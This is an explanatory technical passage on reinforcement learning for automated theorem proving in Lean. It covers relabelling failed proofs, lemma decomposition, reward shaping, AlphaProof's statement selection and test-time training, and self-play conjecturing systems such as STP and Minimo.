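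Suppose the prover is given the facts that Alice is Bob's parent and Bob is Charlie's parent, and tries to prove that Charlie has a grandchild. It fails, but it derives that Alice is Charlie's grandparent. Relabelling makes this fact the goal, and the statements used to derive it become positive examples. A search that derives thousands of statements can provide millions of examples, so Aygün and colleagues train on a sample that favours short statements, which are closer to a contradiction.

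The system ran for seven days on 1,116 conjectures, starting from an untrained network. It proved 949 with relabelling and 753 without. The same prover without a network proved 490. The difference was largest where proofs were rarest. In one group of 143 conjectures, the prover without a network proved six, the system trained on successful proofs alone proved eight, and the system with relabelling proved 86. The system trained on these same conjectures, so the figures don't measure performance on new ones.

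Relabelling suits this prover because the prover derives new facts from those it already has. Lean tactics, however, mostly work backwards from the goal, so a failed attempt leaves many unproved goals and few proved facts. Relabelling our failed proof would yield two small theorems, that n + 1 ≥ 1 and that 20 leaves remainder 8, and training on them would help a competent prover little.

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) applies relabelling to a system that invents its own conjectures. Many of these are false, such as 2 + 1 = 0, but the failed searches still prove other statements. The relabelled results train both the prover and the conjecture generator, and in the experiments this training was crucial for progress to harder statements.

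### Credit for lemmas

A prover can get more useful intermediate results by planning them in advance. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used a large general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, to break each theorem into a series of lemmas, written as `have` statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs. A 7-billion-parameter prover then tried to prove each lemma separately.

Suppose a proof needs three lemmas, and the prover has an independent 5% chance of proving each in one attempt. It would need 8,000 attempts on average to get all three right in a single proof, but only 60 to prove them one at a time. Proving them separately works only if the plan is right, since a false lemma would use up attempts without ever being proved.

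A good plan for our example would contain h2 and h7. Ren and colleagues turn each lemma into two training statements, one that assumes the earlier lemmas and one that doesn't. Proving h7 takes only a short calculation if h2 is assumed, but otherwise the prover has to solve the whole problem. A proof of either lemma can enter the expert-iteration data even if the main theorem stays unproved.

If the prover proves every lemma, the program joins the proofs into a proof of the theorem. Ren and colleagues did this for problems that the small prover could not solve directly. They added DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to each proof, which gave them a few hundred examples for training the final model.

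The paper's reinforcement learning stage gives no credit for lemmas proved in a failed attempt, although its subtitle refers to reinforcement learning for subgoal decomposition. The reward depends on whether Lean accepts the whole proof, with a penalty early in training for proofs that leave out lemmas from the model's plan.

Lin and colleagues take their lemmas from failed proofs. They use the Lean tactic `extract_goal` to turn each unsolved goal and its hypotheses into a separate statement. The leftover goal in h7 would become a useful exercise, but the failed base case would become "n + 1 ≥ 1 implies False", which has no proof, so they also add the negation of every extracted statement. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) breaks up a theorem at test time, without this kind of training, when Goedel-Prover-V2 can't prove it directly.

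### Valid steps that lead nowhere

The main objection to partial credit is that a step can be valid without being useful. Kim and Yun give an example from their own model's attempt at a 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad problem about functions on the integers that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. The model substituted nine pairs of numbers into the equation, simplified the results and called `omega`, which can't reason about an unknown function. Only the `omega` call caused an error. Kim and Yun say the earlier steps weren't penalised, although their formula gives them −0.05. They acknowledge that the method doesn't detect the lack of progress.

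A positive reward for valid tactics would make this problem worse. Suppose a model got 0.1 for each valid tactic and 1 for a complete proof. A four-tactic proof would earn 1.4, while a failed attempt that proved 20 trivial facts, each with one tactic, would earn 2. Training would then favour proving trivial facts over proving the theorem.

Potential-based reward shaping prevents this. It assigns each proof state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward for a step from s to s′:

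γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Kim and Yun cite a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues that added rewards of this form leave the set of best policies unchanged. With γ = 1, the reason is a simple cancellation. The added rewards over an attempt with N steps sum to

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + … + (Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})) = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potential Φ must depend only on the state. All attempts at a theorem start in the same state s₀, so if every final state has potential 0, each attempt's total reward changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the ranking of attempts doesn't change. For example, if proving h2 raises the potential by 0.5, the model gains 0.5 at that step and loses it by the end of the attempt.

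This guarantee has a drawback when every attempt fails. GRPO gives each attempt a single advantage based on its total reward, so a constant added to every total cancels out. A policy-gradient method that credits each step with all later rewards has the same problem on average, because the potential acts only as a baseline. A good potential can reduce noise, but it can't give the average update a direction when the checker rejects everything. Methods that look only a few steps ahead can get a useful signal from the potential, though they introduce some bias.

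Kim and Yun's step rewards don't meet the condition. Kim and Yun show that the rewards in any single attempt can be written as differences in potential, but they define a separate potential for each attempt. Under their formula, the same starting state has potential −4 in a successful four-step proof and 0.3 in a rejected attempt with two valid and two failing steps. Their training also uses each step's score by itself, without adding later rewards, so the potentials never cancel. They tried adding up the rewards, but this made training unstable and lowered pass@64 on miniF2F from 59.2% to 57.5%. They present potential-based shaping as motivation for their design and claim no formal guarantee.

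The early penalty in DeepSeek-Prover-V2 doesn't meet the condition either, because a correct proof that departs from the plan earns less reward than one that follows it. Ren and colleagues report that the penalty improved accuracy in practice, especially on theorems that need several steps.

Repair, relabelling and training on separate lemmas don't need the condition, because they don't change the reward for the original theorem. They create new tasks, and the model is rewarded on each only if its proof passes the checker. Useless steps can still get into the training data as proofs of useless theorems, so Aygün and colleagues choose relabelled goals by size, and Ren and colleagues take lemmas from a plan.

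## Choosing which statements to attempt, and for how long

Repair, relabelling and training on lemmas all get more out of failed attempts. A trainer can also prevent many failures by choosing statements that the model sometimes proves, but the set of such statements changes as the model learns. The table shows this change using the earlier formula p = q^L, for a model that gets each of L steps right with probability q.

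| q | 3-step proof | 10-step proof | 30-step proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.1% | about 0% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 2.8% | 0.002% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 35% | 4.2% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 90% | 74% |

At q = 0.5, the model can learn from the 3-step statement but almost never proves the other two. At q = 0.9, it proves the 10-step statement about a third of the time and occasionally proves the 30-step one. This progress depends on having statements of intermediate length, so supplying them is itself a way to explore, as with the graded inequalities of Polu and colleagues.

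Dong and Ma (2025) point out in *STP* that training on a fixed set of statements can waste much of the computation spent on sampling proofs. They cite an earlier expert-iteration run on LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 Lean statements translated from ordinary mathematics problems, where 98.5% of that computation produced no accepted proof.

### AlphaProof's 80 million statements

People have written far more mathematics problems in ordinary language than in Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore used auto-formalization, machine translation of mathematical statements into a formal language. They began with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand, and trained a version of Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to do the same.

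The translator was then improved with a form of expert iteration. It produced new translations of problems that already had a trusted one, and a low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove that the two were equivalent. Translations proved equivalent were added to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

The translator turned about 1 million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Hubert and colleagues sampled several translations of each problem to make it more likely that at least one was faithful, and repeated the process as the translator improved. If a problem asked for an answer, they inserted plausible answers into the statement.

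Many of the 80 million statements must be mistranslations, but AlphaProof can still train on them. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that x² ≥ x for every real number x ≥ 1, and the translation leaves out the condition x ≥ 1. The translated statement is false, because x = 1/2 gives 1/4 ≥ 1/2. Lean can check a proof that it is false as reliably as any other proof. A mistranslation therefore doesn't teach the model incorrect mathematics, whereas a wrong answer key would reward incorrect reasoning.

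Bad translations can still make the training set less useful. For example, if a statement's hypotheses contradict each other, anything follows from them and the prover learns little from the proof. On the 50 representative IMO problems mentioned earlier, the translator got 81% right in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics. AlphaProof is also weakest in combinatorics. Hubert and colleagues report that it solved 11% of historical IMO combinatorics problems with two minutes on one TPU per problem, compared with 45% in algebra. Poor translations may be part of the reason, but combinatorics may also be harder to prove in Lean.

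Goedel-Prover's training statements also came from auto-formalization, according to *Bourbaki* (2025), a paper on another approach to theorem proving.

### Disproof as a source of successes

If a system only tried to prove statements, every attempt at a false one would fail, and the system couldn't distinguish it from a very hard true one. AlphaProof avoids this by choosing randomly between proof and disproof, so half of the attempts in the main training phase aim at the negation. In the example above, the negation is that some real number x has x² < x, which the prover can prove by supplying x = 1/2.

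Suppose a system spends half of its attempts at each statement trying to prove the negation. If an attempt to disprove a false statement succeeds with probability r, the first success takes 2/r attempts on average, whereas a system that never tried disproof would never succeed on that statement. However, half of the attempts at every true statement are bound to fail, so if an attempt to prove it succeeds with probability p, the first proof takes 2/p attempts on average instead of 1/p. Splitting attempts this way is worthwhile when the training set contains many false statements.

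Disproof is also useful after training. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof used it to eliminate wrong candidate answers. In searches of up to ten minutes per candidate, it refuted 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6, the hardest in the competition.

### Training on counterexamples

Most provers get little practice at disproof because most of their training statements are true. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, created practice problems by removing a hypothesis from a proved theorem. For example, the theorem that every prime number n > 2 is odd becomes false without the condition n > 2, because 2 is an even prime.

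In general, the original theorem says that H₁(x) and H₂(x) together imply C(x). If we drop H₁, a counterexample is an x that satisfies H₂ but not C. Such an x must also violate H₁, since otherwise the original theorem would imply C(x). This gives the model an easier goal that can earn partial credit. The main goal is worth 0.8 and the easier one 0.2:

| Candidate | Violates n > 2 | Prime and not odd | Reward if Lean accepts the proofs |
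|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | yes | 1.0 |
| 1 | yes | no | 0.2 |
| 9 | no | no | 0 |

A program applied this method to about 322,000 theorems and produced 575,000 candidate problems. Some have no counterexample, because a theorem may still hold without a hypothesis that one proof uses. Li, Li and colleagues then trained two models by expert iteration, one to suggest counterexamples and one to write the Lean proofs. On held-out problems of the same kind, pass@1 reached about 49% with both rewards and 43% with only the main reward.

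The trained pair also solved 222 of 1,058 problems translated from a collection based on textbooks of counterexamples, with one attempt at each, while the best existing prover in the comparison solved 127. Most of the gain came from better proofs. In a separate test on these problems, training only the model that suggests counterexamples raised pass@1 from 14.1% to 15.2%, while training only the proof writer raised it to 19.1%.

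The results on held-out problems are uncertain because an earlier draft of the paper misstated the main goal as finding an x that satisfies the conclusion, instead of one that violates it. In our example, 3 would meet that goal because it is prime and odd, but it doesn't refute the statement. Li, Li and colleagues don't say in the corrected version whether they repeated the experiments. The textbook problems come from a separate source, so the error did not change them.

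Lean also checks only that a counterexample exists, so the proof may use a different counterexample than the suggested one. A bad suggestion can then earn a reward.

### AlphaProof's matchmaker

AlphaProof uses a program called the matchmaker to choose the next statement for each of the computers that search for proofs. Its priorities depend on earlier results, and Hubert and colleagues give the weights:

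| Record of the statement | Weight |
|---|---|
| New, or fewer than 8 attempts so far | 1.0 |
| Solved in some, but not all, of the last N attempts | 1.0 |
| Still unsolved after 8 attempts | 0.1 |
| Proved in 12 consecutive attempts | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

AlphaProof gives every statement eight initial attempts, then concentrates on those it solves only some of the time. It rarely returns to statements it solves reliably, and never to one it has disproved.

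Suppose 10% of the statements are new or sometimes solved, 30% are unsolved, 40% are mastered and 20% are disproved. If the matchmaker picks statements in proportion to their weights, 77% of the attempts go to the new or sometimes solved statements, 23% to the unsolved ones and 0.3% to the mastered ones. Picking statements uniformly would give the first group only 10%.

The paper does not specify how failed disproofs count under these rules. Half of the attempts at a true statement try to prove its negation, so they must fail. If they counted as ordinary failures, AlphaProof would appear to solve even the easiest theorem only some of the time. Twelve successes in a row would then require AlphaProof to be assigned the proof rather than the disproof twelve times in a row, which has a 1 in 4,096 chance. Presumably the matchmaker treats the two kinds of attempt differently.

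### Longer searches after failures

The matchmaker also sets a limit on the number of simulations in each search. A statement without recent failures gets 250. Each failure among the last N results multiplies this limit by 1.17, up to a cap of 16,000, so eight failures raise it to about 880.

| Failures among the last N results | Simulations for the next attempt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 |
| 4 | 470 |
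| 8 | 880 |
| 16 | 3,080 |
| 27 or more | 16,000 |

Neither the paper nor its supplementary tables give the value of N. If N were 8, the budget could never exceed 880. The cap matters only if N is at least 27, so N is probably at least that large.

Short first searches use little compute and settle the easy statements. They also limit the compute spent trying to disprove true statements, since those searches always use their full budget. As AlphaProof improves, successes replace old failures in the record and the budget shrinks again.

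The budget rule counteracts the low weight of unsolved statements. A statement with 15 recent failures gets more than ten times the starting budget, so even at a tenth of a new statement's weight, it receives slightly more total search. At the cap, it receives more than six times as much as a new statement. This assumes that the matchmaker picks statements in proportion to their weights, that N is large enough, and that every search uses its full budget.

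Hubert and colleagues do not compare the matchmaker with uniform selection or a fixed budget, so it is unclear how much these rules contributed to AlphaProof's results.

### Provers that write their own statements

A translated training set is fixed, and a prover may eventually master everything within its reach. Dong and Ma argue that a model is unlikely to learn university-level techniques from school-level problems alone. Their Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) therefore writes new statements during training. A single model serves as both the prover and the "conjecturer", which writes the statements:

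1. The conjecturer receives a theorem, an accepted proof and a lemma that the proof uses. It writes a related statement, called a conjecture.
2. The prover makes K attempts at each conjecture and each dataset statement that is still unproved. At most half of the attempts go to conjectures.
3. The prover trains on accepted proofs of statements with a pass rate below 1/2.
4. The conjecturer trains on conjectures with a pass rate above 0 and no higher than 1/4, if an accepted proof uses the supplied lemma.

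For example, suppose K is 32. A conjecture with five accepted proofs can help train both the prover and the conjecturer, while one with 12 trains only the prover. A conjecture with 20 accepted proofs is too easy to train either, and one with none provides no proof to learn from. As the prover improves, the pass rates of familiar conjectures rise above 1/4, so the conjecturer must write harder ones to stay within the range.

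Dong and Ma trained STP from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, generating 3.6 million conjectures and about 241 million proofs. STP proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, compared with about 13% for the best earlier system trained by expert iteration. Both systems attempted these statements during training, so the figures don't measure performance on new problems. On the miniF2F test set, the final model solved 65.0% at pass@3,200. This was the best result for a whole-proof model at the time, but later provers have scored much higher.

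Dong and Ma ran a more controlled comparison in Isabelle, another proof assistant. They took several checkpoints from an STP run and continued from each with STP, expert iteration or sampling without training. STP proved more statements for the same number of generated proofs.

The conjectures explain most of this advantage. At a checkpoint that had proved about 11.4% of LeanWorkbook, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the remaining statements succeeded, so they proved at most 131 of roughly 79,000 statements, or less than 0.2%. By contrast, the prover proved at least 47% of STP's conjectures.

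*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, the 2024 paper that applied relabelling to conjectures, describes Minimo, a system that starts with even less, having only the axioms of a subject and an untrained model. An untrained model would normally write gibberish, so a program restricts its conjectures to tokens that can lead to a well-formed statement. Minimo then uses tree search to try to prove each conjecture.

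Minimo measures the difficulty of a proved conjecture by the probability the current model assigns to its proof. It labels the 10% of conjectures with the least probable proofs "hard", the 50% with the most probable proofs "trivial", and the rest "easy". The model learns to write conjectures for a given label, so Minimo can prompt it for hard ones.

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* reports results for Minimo over five rounds of 200 conjectures each in logic, arithmetic and group theory. In group theory, the average proof grew from 2.67 to 5 steps. Minimo also became better at proving theorems chosen by people, 35 from a logic textbook and 10 from a teaching game about natural numbers. Only the final model could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on m. These tests are small, but they show that practice on invented statements can improve performance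 on theorems that people chose.

### Do generated statements become trivial or ugly?

A low pass rate shows that a statement is hard for the prover, but the difficulty may come from pointless complexity. In Minimo's last round of group theory, the conjecture with the longest proof was

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))

where e is the identity element, which leaves everything unchanged when multiplied. Both sides of the conclusion therefore equal e, but the proof takes nine steps. Minimo can't save its theorems as lemmas for later proofs, so it mostly makes conjectures harder by making them longer.

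Conjectures can also become too easy. When Minimo trained without relabelling, its provable conjectures ended up easy in all three subjects, probably because it failed to prove 80–90% of its early conjectures, and those failed attempts gave it no examples of true statements.

Dong and Ma's STP uses two measures against these problems. The first, an elegance filter, divides the length of a conjecture's shortest proof by the length of the conjecture and removes the 20% of conjectures with the lowest ratios. A 400-character statement with a 40-character proof has a ratio of 0.1 and would probably be removed. But the filter always removes the same share, so if the ratios fell across all conjectures, the cutoff would fall too.

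The second measure gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved statements in LeanWorkbook, which keeps them close to problems that people chose and keeps algebra, number theory and calculus all represented. According to *LeanConjecturer*, however, STP still tends to concentrate on particular topics, and its training is unstable. Dong and Ma deal with the instability by retraining the final model from the base model on proofs collected throughout the run.

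Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, analyse the problem mathematically. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two theorems only if every prover in a given class has nearly the same chance of proving both. A simple conjecturer moves at random from one theorem to a linked one, and the prover trains on the results. Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the prover knows grows exponentially if training errors are small enough and every finite set A of theorems satisfies

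κ × (number of links that leave A) ≥ sum of the numbers of links at each theorem in A

for some constant κ. This means that at least 1/κ of the random steps from A lead to new theorems. A branching network in which every theorem has three links and there are no loops satisfies the condition with κ = 3. A single chain of theorems does not, because a stretch of n neighbouring theorems has at most two links to the outside, however large n is.

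Chen and Li also count the theorems within a fixed number of links of those the prover knows, because the number of known theorems could grow exponentially even if every new one were just a longer sum. They propose a conjecturer that spreads out its statements to increase this count. For example, two statements that each have ten theorems nearby give access to 20 theorems if they share none, but only ten if they share them all.

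This would favour variety, but Chen and Li offer only proofs, with no experiments. Their method also assumes that a program can efficiently list a theorem's neighbours. This is a strong assumption, because whether two theorems are neighbours depends on how every prover in the class would perform.

Drift is therefore a problem, but self-written statements can still be useful, since both STP and Minimo got better at solving problems that people wrote. AlphaProof is less prone to drift because its statements start as human problems, but it depends on people to supply them.

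### What a low priority for unsolved statements gives up

The statements that a prover has never solved include the ones whose proofs would be most valuable. Suppose AlphaProof has failed at a statement many times and now samples it at a weight of 0.1. If training on other statements then raises its success probability to 5% per attempt, the first proof still takes 20 attempts on average, and those attempts take ten times as long to accumulate as they would at full weight. The statement regains its full weight only after that first proof.

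The matchmaker can't distinguish a statement the system is close to proving from one it has no chance of proving, because both have a record of only failures. Some statements can't be proved or disproved from Lean's axioms. The larger search budgets help with statements that need a longer search, but not with those that need a tactic the model almost never generates.

STP keeps attempting unproved dataset statements, but its conjecturer never learns from conjectures that the prover failed to prove. Training therefore treats an important conjecture that needs a new idea the same as a false one. The conjecturer learns to write statements just beyond what the prover can do reliably, which is good for steady progress, but training doesn't reward it for posing deeper questions.

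Giving every unsolved statement full priority would take a lot of compute. In Dong and Ma's Isabelle experiment, such statements took about 19,000 attempts per accepted proof. Giving them low priority makes sense when the aim is to improve a prover in general, but a user who needs one particular theorem has to concentrate on it, as test-time reinforcement learning does.

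## Test-time reinforcement learning on a single hard problem

Test-time reinforcement learning continues a model's training after it receives the target statement. If the checker rejects every attempt at the target, the system generates related statements, called variants, and trains on the ones it proves. It then tries the target again with the improved model.

Suppose the target has a 20-step proof and the model gets each step right with probability q = 0.25. By the earlier formula p = q^L, an attempt succeeds about once in a trillion, so 100,000 attempts would almost certainly produce no accepted proofs to learn from. A variant with a 5-step proof succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, so one attempt at each of 100,000 such variants would produce about 100 accepted proofs. If training on these and on slightly harder variants raises q to 0.7, an attempt at the target succeeds about once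 in 1,250. This works only if the target needs the same steps as the variants.

In the Lean community chat thread *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, Rute (2024) argues that the usual alternatives, independent sampling and tree search, waste effort because their attempts share little information. Independent samples share none, and the branches of a search tree share only their opening steps, so a prover may struggle with similar subgoals in many branches. Training records which goals the prover could solve and how, and all later searches can use that information. Rute knew of only one earlier system, TacticZero, that used reinforcement learning to prove a single theorem.

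### How AlphaProof generates variants

AlphaProof's variants come mostly from Google's language model Gemini. Hubert and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Gemini receives the target in Lean, along with examples from a collection of 791 pairs of a problem and a variant.
2. It writes single variants or related sets, such as a breakdown of the problem into parts. A separate program systematically alters the target's hypotheses and goals.
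3. Lean checks that each candidate is a well-formed statement, but not whether it is true.
4. Promising variants, such as those whose text closely resembles the target, become the starting points for another round. There are up to 15 rounds.

After removing duplicates, the system has hundreds of thousands of variants for each target. The example variants follow classic problem-solving advice, such as simplifying the problem, generalizing it, proposing a lemma or looking for an analogy. According to Rute, Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind gave simple cases in a podcast, such as proving a statement only for even numbers, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit.

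Problem 2 of the 2020 IMO shows how variants can help. It concerns real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 with a + b + c + d = 1, and the task is to prove that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) a^a b^b c^c d^d < 1

The variants in this table are invented for illustration and do not come from AlphaProof:

| Type | Variant | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification | If a ≥ b > 0 and a + b = 1, then (a + 2b) a^a b^b < 1 | Yes |
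| Lemma | Under the original conditions, a^a b^b c^c d^d ≤ a² + b² + c² + d² | Yes |
| Generalization | The original statement with d ≥ 0 instead of d > 0 | No |

The generalization fails when a = 1 and the other numbers are 0, because the left side is then exactly 1 (Lean defines 0^0 as 1). A disproof of it is still a valid training example.

The lemma is the most useful of the three. AlphaProof's proof of the original problem, which Hubert and colleagues print in their supplement, has two tactics. The first brings in a library theorem that gives exactly this lemma, and the second, `nlinarith`, does the remaining algebra. A model that has practised the lemma should be more likely to write the first tactic.

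The example also shows that textual similarity to the target is a crude way to choose useful variants. The false generalization is almost identical to the target, while the lemma looks quite different.

### Training on the target and its variants

AlphaProof starts from the network produced by its main training and runs the same loop on the target and its variants. Some of the settings are different. Hubert and colleagues give these values:

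| Setting | Main training | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations in a first search | 250 | 125 |
| Increase in budget per recent failure | ×1.17 | ×2 |
| Attempts before an unsolved statement loses priority | 8 | 5 |
| Share of training data from a fixed set | 10% | 25% |
| Stored pairs from the system's own proofs | 60 million | 20 million |
| Training steps | 1 million | 2.5 million |

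The search budget therefore starts lower but rises much faster. If the cap of 16,000 simulations also applies at test time, a statement reaches it after seven recent failures instead of 27. The fixed set contains human proofs and, at test time, samples from the main model. Its larger share probably helps prevent the network from forgetting general skills as it specialises.

When AlphaProof proves a target, the matchmaker stops assigning that target and its variants. A single run can include many targets, with all their variants in one pool. Hubert and colleagues obtained their benchmark results this way.

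### Results on competition problems

The main tests were formal-imo, a set of 258 past non-geometry IMO problems, and PutnamBench-test, a held-out set of 189 problems from the Putnam university competition. People had translated all the problems into Lean. The table gives the percentage solved and the average computing budget per problem for these two sets and miniF2F.

| Method | Budget per problem | miniF2F test | formal-imo | PutnamBench-test |
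|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The longer training budget added about 38 problems on formal-imo and 32 on PutnamBench-test compared with 12 TPU-hours of search. Most of the formal-imo gain came within the first 50 TPU-days, while most of the PutnamBench-test gain came later. Search had already solved nearly all of miniF2F, leaving little to gain.

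The results on formal-imo varied greatly by subject:

| Method and budget | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 53.1 | 61.3 | 13.5 |
| Training, 50 TPU-days | 67.9 | 70.3 | 17.6 |
| Training, 500 TPU-days | 72.6 | 75.7 | 20.3 |

The number of combinatorics problems AlphaProof solved rose only from about 10 to 16 out of 77. Even after 500 TPU-days per problem, its success rate in combinatorics was less than half its success rate in algebra after two minutes of search. One possible reason is that simplified combinatorics problems can often be solved by checking every case, and the model may learn nothing about n objects from a proof that lists all arrangements of four.

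Training did not beat search on every type of problem. On the 20 PutnamBench-test problems classed as geometry, AlphaProof solved 39.5% with 12 TPU-hours of search and 35% after 500 TPU-days of training. The difference is about one problem, so it may be due to chance.

### The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad

Google DeepMind applied the method to the 2024 IMO problems. Before the organisers released the problems, the team stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed all its settings. AlphaProof then proved problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of test-time training on each. Problem 6 was the hardest in the competition, and only five of the 609 contestants solved it.

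AlphaProof did not solve problems 3 and 5, both in combinatorics. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved problem 4, the geometry problem, within 19 seconds of receiving its formal version. The two systems' four solutions earned 28 of 42 points, one below the gold-medal threshold, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Human contestants had two 4.5-hour sessions for the six problems.

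Lean experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand, and problem 5 was so hard to state that their first attempts failed within the first day. Hubert and colleagues had consulted the two mathematicians who judged the proofs, and the judges cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal statements. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated problems 1, 2 and 6, the ones AlphaProof solved, so the hand translation probably did not decide the result.

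Problems 1, 2, 5 and 6 asked for an answer as well as a proof. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python programs, suggested 500 candidate answers per problem, and the correct one was among them every time. AlphaProof then used the quick disproofs described earlier to narrow the lists. It found no proof for problem 5.

AlphaProof's contest and benchmark results come from different evaluations. In a chat thread started by Wieser (2025), *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, Thomas Moulin asked why a figure in the paper marks problem 2 of 2024 as unsolved when the paper also prints AlphaProof's proof of it. The archived thread contains no reply. AlphaProof probably solved the problem during the contest but not in the later benchmark run. If so, whether test-time training solves a particular problem depends partly on the run.

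### Adaptation or more computation

Hubert and colleagues conclude that test-time training often finds proofs that larger searches can't. The benchmark results are weaker evidence for this than they first appear, because the two training budgets were 100 and 1,000 times as large as that of the longest reported search, which used 12 TPU-hours per problem.

A rough extrapolation shows why this matters. Going from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours of search, a factor of 360, raised the formal-imo result by 10.5 percentage points and the PutnamBench-test result by 11.5. This is 4.1 and 4.5 points for every tenfold increase. If search continued to improve at the same rate, it would compare with test-time training as follows:

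| Budget per problem | Method | formal-imo | PutnamBench-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 TPU-days | Search, extrapolated | 52 | 48 |
| 50 TPU-days | Training, measured | 54 | 46 |
| 500 TPU-days | Search, extrapolated | 56 | 53 |
| 500 TPU-days | Training, measured | 58 | 56 |

The extrapolated search results are within about three points of the measured training results. However, the extrapolation is a straight line through two points, which is a poor forecast, and search may well level off, as it did in Lample and colleagues' experiments with a fixed model. AlphaProof's main training had also achieved results that longer searches with earlier networks did not. Adaptation therefore plausibly helps, but these benchmark scores alone are not enough to determine how much.

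The shared runs make the results even harder to interpret. The network practised on variants of many competition problems, so it could have solved one target by learning from another target's variants. It might also have improved simply because it trained for longer. The runs averaged 500 TPU-days for each of 258 problems, or 129,000 in total, compared with roughly 80,000 for AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning. A better test would compare this network with one trained on general statements using the same amount of compute.

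The variants may also contain mathematical ideas from Gemini. If Gemini proposes the key lemma, AlphaProof still has to prove it and recognise where to use it, but does not have to invent it. The same issue arose with the planner in BFS-Prover-V2.

Hubert and colleagues report that both the quality and the number of variants affect the results. The effect of quality is some evidence that extra compute alone does not explain the improvement. However, better variants may contain more of Gemini's ideas.

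Rute also thinks test-time training is probably the main reason for AlphaProof's advantage. He cites Kohli's remark in the podcast that earlier approaches could not have solved the 2024 problems even with months of computing. But those approaches also lacked AlphaProof's main training on 80 million statements, so the remark doesn't show whether the advantage comes mainly from test-time training or from the main training.

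A fair comparison between test-time training and a longer search would measure success at equal cost. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) takes this approach in a comparison with AlphaProof Nexus, a newer system from Google DeepMind, on six problems posed by Paul Erdős. It sets the same dollar limit per attempt for every problem, varies that limit, and records what each attempt had cost when it produced its first valid proof. The same method could show at what budget, if any, test-time training becomes the better choice.

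### Aristotle and Seed-Prover

Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover that also trains at test time, but on lemmas instead of variants. A language model first writes a proof in ordinary language, breaks it into short lemmas and translates them into Lean. Aristotle then alternates between two steps:

1. It searches for proofs of the main problem and the lemmas.
2. If the main problem is still unsolved, it trains the model on records of these searches.

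After a failed attempt, a language model also receives the list of lemmas, each marked as proved or unproved. It keeps the proved lemmas and suggests new ones, because the original plan may have been wrong or its steps may have been too large.

AlphaProof's variants only need to resemble the target, whereas each of Aristotle's lemmas is part of a possible proof of it. This should make the lemmas more relevant, but their usefulness depends on the quality of the plan. Aristotle reduces its dependence on any one plan by working on many in parallel. Different plans often need similar lemmas, so training on a success in one plan can help with the others. Harmonic reports that this sped up its work on lemmas for the 2025 IMO.

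Test-time training also helps with unfamiliar definitions, according to *Aristotle*. The library has few theorems about a new definition, so the prover has to build its arguments from long chains of basic commands. For example, on problem 3 of the 2025 IMO, Aristotle defined the set of primes p for which f(p) > 1, a set that the problem never mentions and the library has no theorems about. After training on its first attempts, a model can reuse the chains of commands that worked.

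Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, a gold-medal result. As with AlphaProof, people translated the statements by hand, a language model suggested the answers, and a separate program handled geometry. Harmonic states that before the competition, test-time training solved difficult problems that the base model had failed to solve with the same search budget. This comparison is closer to what is needed than AlphaProof's, but Harmonic gives no figures for it, and the search budget doesn't include the compute used for retraining.

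ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which achieved a gold-medal result at the same competition, uses variants earlier, during ordinary training. When a training problem is too hard for the model to solve in one pass, another component writes easier versions and adds them to the training set, according to *Seed-Prover* (2025).

During training, Seed-Prover's prompts randomly include proved lemmas, failed lemmas, earlier attempts and Lean's error messages. This teaches the model to use such material on a new problem, so it can build on its earlier attempts without any change to its parameters. However, a prompt has limited space, while training can draw on millions of proof steps. The two gold-medal systems differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show which approach is better.

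### Test-time rewards without a proof checker

The same idea can work without Lean if another program can grade the attempts. Hubert and colleagues mention two other methods from 2025. One is LADDER, by Simonds and Yoshiyama, which trains a model on repeatedly simplified versions of integration problems and checks the answers numerically. To find the integral of x²eˣ, for example, a model could first practise on xeˣ and eˣ. The numerical check can be very reliable because a wrong formula usually gives visibly wrong values at a few test points.

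The other method, by Zuo and colleagues, is itself called TTRL, for test-time reinforcement learning. It works on mathematics problems that are written in ordinary language and have unknown answers. The reward comes from a majority vote, in which the model's most common answer counts as correct.

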